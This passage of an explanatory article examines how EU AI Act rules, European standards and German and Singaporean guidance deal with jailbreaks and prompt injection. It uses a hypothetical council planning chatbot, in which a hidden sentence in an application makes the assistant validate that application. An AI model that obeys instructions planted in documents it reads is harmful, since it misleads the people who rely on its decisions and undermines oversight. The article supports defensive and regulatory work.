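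One addition to the bans deals with jailbreaks more directly than Article 15 does. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer a system that foreseeably generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, which, according to the regulation's introductory text, includes circumvention "without significant technical modification". A jailbreak typed into a chatbot needs no technical modification. The same text suggests refusal training, safe prompt design and filters, and requires companies to correct misuse that others observe or report. An operator who gets around the safeguards to make such material also breaks the law. So far, the rule covers only sexual material.

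### Why ETSI's standard doesn't prove compliance

An operator that follows a "harmonised" standard can benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal for that purpose.

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one. ETSI cites the AI Act only as background reading that is "not required for conformance", and the standard has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's articles. Following the standard therefore gives an operator no presumption of conformity with Article 15. An operator could use it as evidence of good practice, but an authority could still find the operator's measures inadequate.

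The Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards, including one on cyber security. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that this work is continuing. Until the standards are finished, operators have to interpret words like "resilient" for themselves. The standards could specify whether operators must test for prompt injection, and with what kinds of attack.

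The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and meets the relevant conditions, authorities will treat it as meeting Article 15's cyber security requirements. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a general product assessment will help against injection only if the assessors consider attacks specific to AI.

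### The council's chatbot under the Act

The Act doesn't apply to a British council serving British residents, so suppose the council is in Ireland. Planning permission isn't among the purposes in Annex III. In discussing bias, the Digital Omnibus also cites tools that assess applications for public permits as an example of systems outside the high-risk category. That example isn't a legal ruling, but it suggests that the planning assistant is not high-risk, even though its errors could affect people's homes.

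Article 15 would then never apply to it. If the model is capable enough, Article 55 would apply to the company that trained it, but would not require that company to protect planning decisions. The council would have to tell residents that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), and support its staff in learning about AI. Even if the council did both, the assistant could still validate any application that contained the right hidden sentence.

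Data protection law would fill part of the gap, because it requires the council to keep residents' personal data secure. It would apply if an injection leaked an objector's phone number, but probably not if the injection only made a summary misleading.

If the council also used the assistant to decide who qualifies for housing benefit, an Annex III purpose, Article 15 would apply. The council would also need written agreements with the suppliers of its model and tools about the information and technical access it needs to comply. The UK Code leaves the council to negotiate such terms itself. If the council put the system into use before December 2027 and didn't significantly change its design, it would have until August 2030 to comply with the EU rules. It is unclear whether editing the system prompt would count as a significant change.

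### German and Singaporean guidance

Germany has to apply the Act, and its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also publishes its own advice. In July 2023, more than two years before David C's post, the BSI warned that indirect prompt injection was an intrinsic weakness of language models built into applications. It knew of no reliable countermeasure that didn't also significantly restrict what the application could do. In 2025 the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published design principles based on "zero trust", under which developers don't automatically trust any part of a system, including the model. This advice would help the planning assistant more than the Act does, because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

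Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide to practical controls. Like the UK Code, they cover a system from design to disposal. A year later the agency consulted on an addendum about agents, which advises operators to map an agent's workflow and identify the points at risk. A map of the planning assistant would show that applicants' documents reach a model that can also record validations. Article 15 gives operators no comparable method for finding such a weakness, but Singapore does not fine operators who ignore its guidelines.
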